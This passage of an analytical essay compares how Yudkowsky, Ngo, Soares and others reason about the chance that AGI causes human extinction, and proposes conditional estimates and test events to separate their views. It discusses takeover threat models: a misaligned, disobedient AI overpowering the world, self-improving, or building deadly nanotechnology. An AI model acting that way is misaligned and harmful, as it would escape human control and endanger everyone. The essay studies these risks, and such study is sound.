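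Historical comparisons can lead to very different priors. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected comparisons such as the effects of human intelligence, corporations and existing AI systems. Depending on how one combines and interprets them, they suggest a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that AGI will cause human extinction by 2070. The odds at the two ends differ by a factor of about 2,000, more than the factor of 361 between 5% and 95%. People who choose different comparisons could therefore disagree widely before considering any specific argument about alignment. But even 1 in 6 is far below Yudkowsky's estimate, and getting from there to 95% would require multiplying the odds by 95.

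Yudkowsky's default is largely a conclusion, and much of it depends on a claim about intelligence. He thinks that solving really hard problems requires searching for actions that lead to desired outcomes, and that a system that searches well for one purpose is close to searching well for others. He compares this to driving, where nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones, because both tasks require nearly the same skills.

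Ngo doubted that abilities are so closely linked. He could imagine an AI far better than humans at proving theorems that had no goals in the outside world. He thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was some evidence for this, since it could reason about many things while doing little to pursue goals. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AI has solved several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less general ability than people had expected. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 had memorised an enormous number of shallow patterns, and that people who don't know what hard problem-solving involves will systematically overestimate how separable abilities are.

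Yudkowsky's description of his disagreement with Ngo suggests a core belief: "There is something forbidden in my model that is not forbidden in yours." Ngo only partly agreed. He said he had in mind a broad range of ways Yudkowsky might be wrong, without predicting any particular one.

Ngo and Yudkowsky then argued about how much evidence such a claim needs. Ngo thought that a deep theory of intelligent behaviour should have made surprising predictions that later came true, and he wanted to hear some. Yudkowsky answered that the theory mostly predicts ordinary things, such as that people who want money will look for ways around a rule that stops them from making it. He said we have only two major examples of general problem-solving, natural selection and humans, so we have to reason from those. Ngo thought that having so few examples made the lack of successful predictions more worrying.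 Soares suggested that their other disagreements might come from their different standards for what one can conclude from a given observation, which could also explain why Yudkowsky's probabilities were more concentrated than Ngo's.

Yudkowsky and Ngo also disagreed about what the pandemic shows about governments. Yudkowsky took it as a sign that they will probably fail to prepare for AGI. Ngo pointed out that one could also conclude that they will restrict new technology at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk of great harm, though he wasn't predicting this. He thought Yudkowsky was selecting the pessimistic interpretation, and Yudkowsky thought the optimistic one was absurd.

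The default seems to be a conclusion for Yudkowsky and closer to a prior for Christiano and Ngo, who haven't found an argument strong enough to move them far from uncertainty. The best candidate for a core belief is the claim about intelligence that supports Yudkowsky's conclusion. But his confidence also reflects a view about evidence that isn't specific to AI, and someone could think his claim about intelligence is probably true and still put the probability of catastrophe at 50% or less.

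### Can individuals have a hard core?

Lakatos was describing scientific communities that worked for decades and published predictions. Historians can identify the core of such a community's research programme by seeing which claims its members kept when predictions failed. Most proponents have informal degrees of belief and no research programme, and they can lower any of those beliefs a little without abandoning any claim.

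A proponent's arguments can also mislead listeners about which beliefs are central. Yudkowsky asked readers not to summarise the first conversation by calling any one point his main idea, because he talks about whatever the other person is stuck on, and that varies. He made the same complaint about his old arguments for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly makes itself more capable. Ngo thought the success of ordinary deep learning had weakened those arguments, because AI had become powerful without recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky replied that he had only ever claimed an AI could improve itself this way *after* becoming capable enough. Depending on their sympathies, readers could see this reply as protecting his core theory from contrary evidence or as pointing out that Ngo had attacked a claim Yudkowsky never made.

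The objection rules out a strict use of Lakatos's terms, but a looser version still works. A belief is central to someone's view to the extent that giving it up would change many of their other answers. Critch's view hardly depends on AI being disobedient, while Soares's argument fails without some form of misalignment. We can tell this without knowing which belief either man would defend to the end. The astronomers who trusted Newton also had degrees of confidence, so a core never required absolute certainty.

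### What would tell the two readings apart?

Conditional estimates from each proponent would be the clearest evidence of whether they share a theory. A researcher could ask several proponents for the chance of catastrophe if alignment is hard, takeoff takes five years and governments respond well, then change one detail at a time until they have answered for every combination. If their answers agree for each combination, they share a theory and disagree only about which combination is likely. If their answers remain far apart even when the researcher specifies every detail they consider important, they have different theories or different standards of evidence.

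In 2021, Carlsmith asked Soares how his optimism would change if takeoff were slower, if it were harder for one system to overpower the rest of the world, or if there were a bigger gap between AGI and AI that could build deadly nanotechnology using mostly its own mind and readily available tools. Carlsmith expected assumptions like these to be an important source of their disagreement.

Events could also help, if they concern something that one model rules out and another allows. An AI that was brilliant at mathematics wouldn't be a good test, because Yudkowsky allowed that a fairly shallow system might prove a famous open conjecture by memorising patterns and searching very widely. He didn't think such a system could build a machine that makes two strawberries identical down to their cells. That would require it to invent a whole field of engineering in which it couldn't run many detailed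 simulations that need little computing power. He expected the first systems able to do this to be able to end the world, and expected the world to end before anyone found a safer way.

Suppose an AI did something that hard under human direction, other developers soon had equally capable systems, and several years passed without a disaster. This would be consistent with Ngo's view but not with Yudkowsky's. If Yudkowsky's estimate then fell close to Ngo's, their disagreement was probably about one detail of how intelligence works. If his estimate hardly changed, that would suggest a deeper difference. Both would have to write down beforehand how much the result would change their minds, so that neither could reinterpret it afterwards. Even then, the test may only be possible to complete if Yudkowsky is wrong, because if he is right about such systems, they may kill everyone first.
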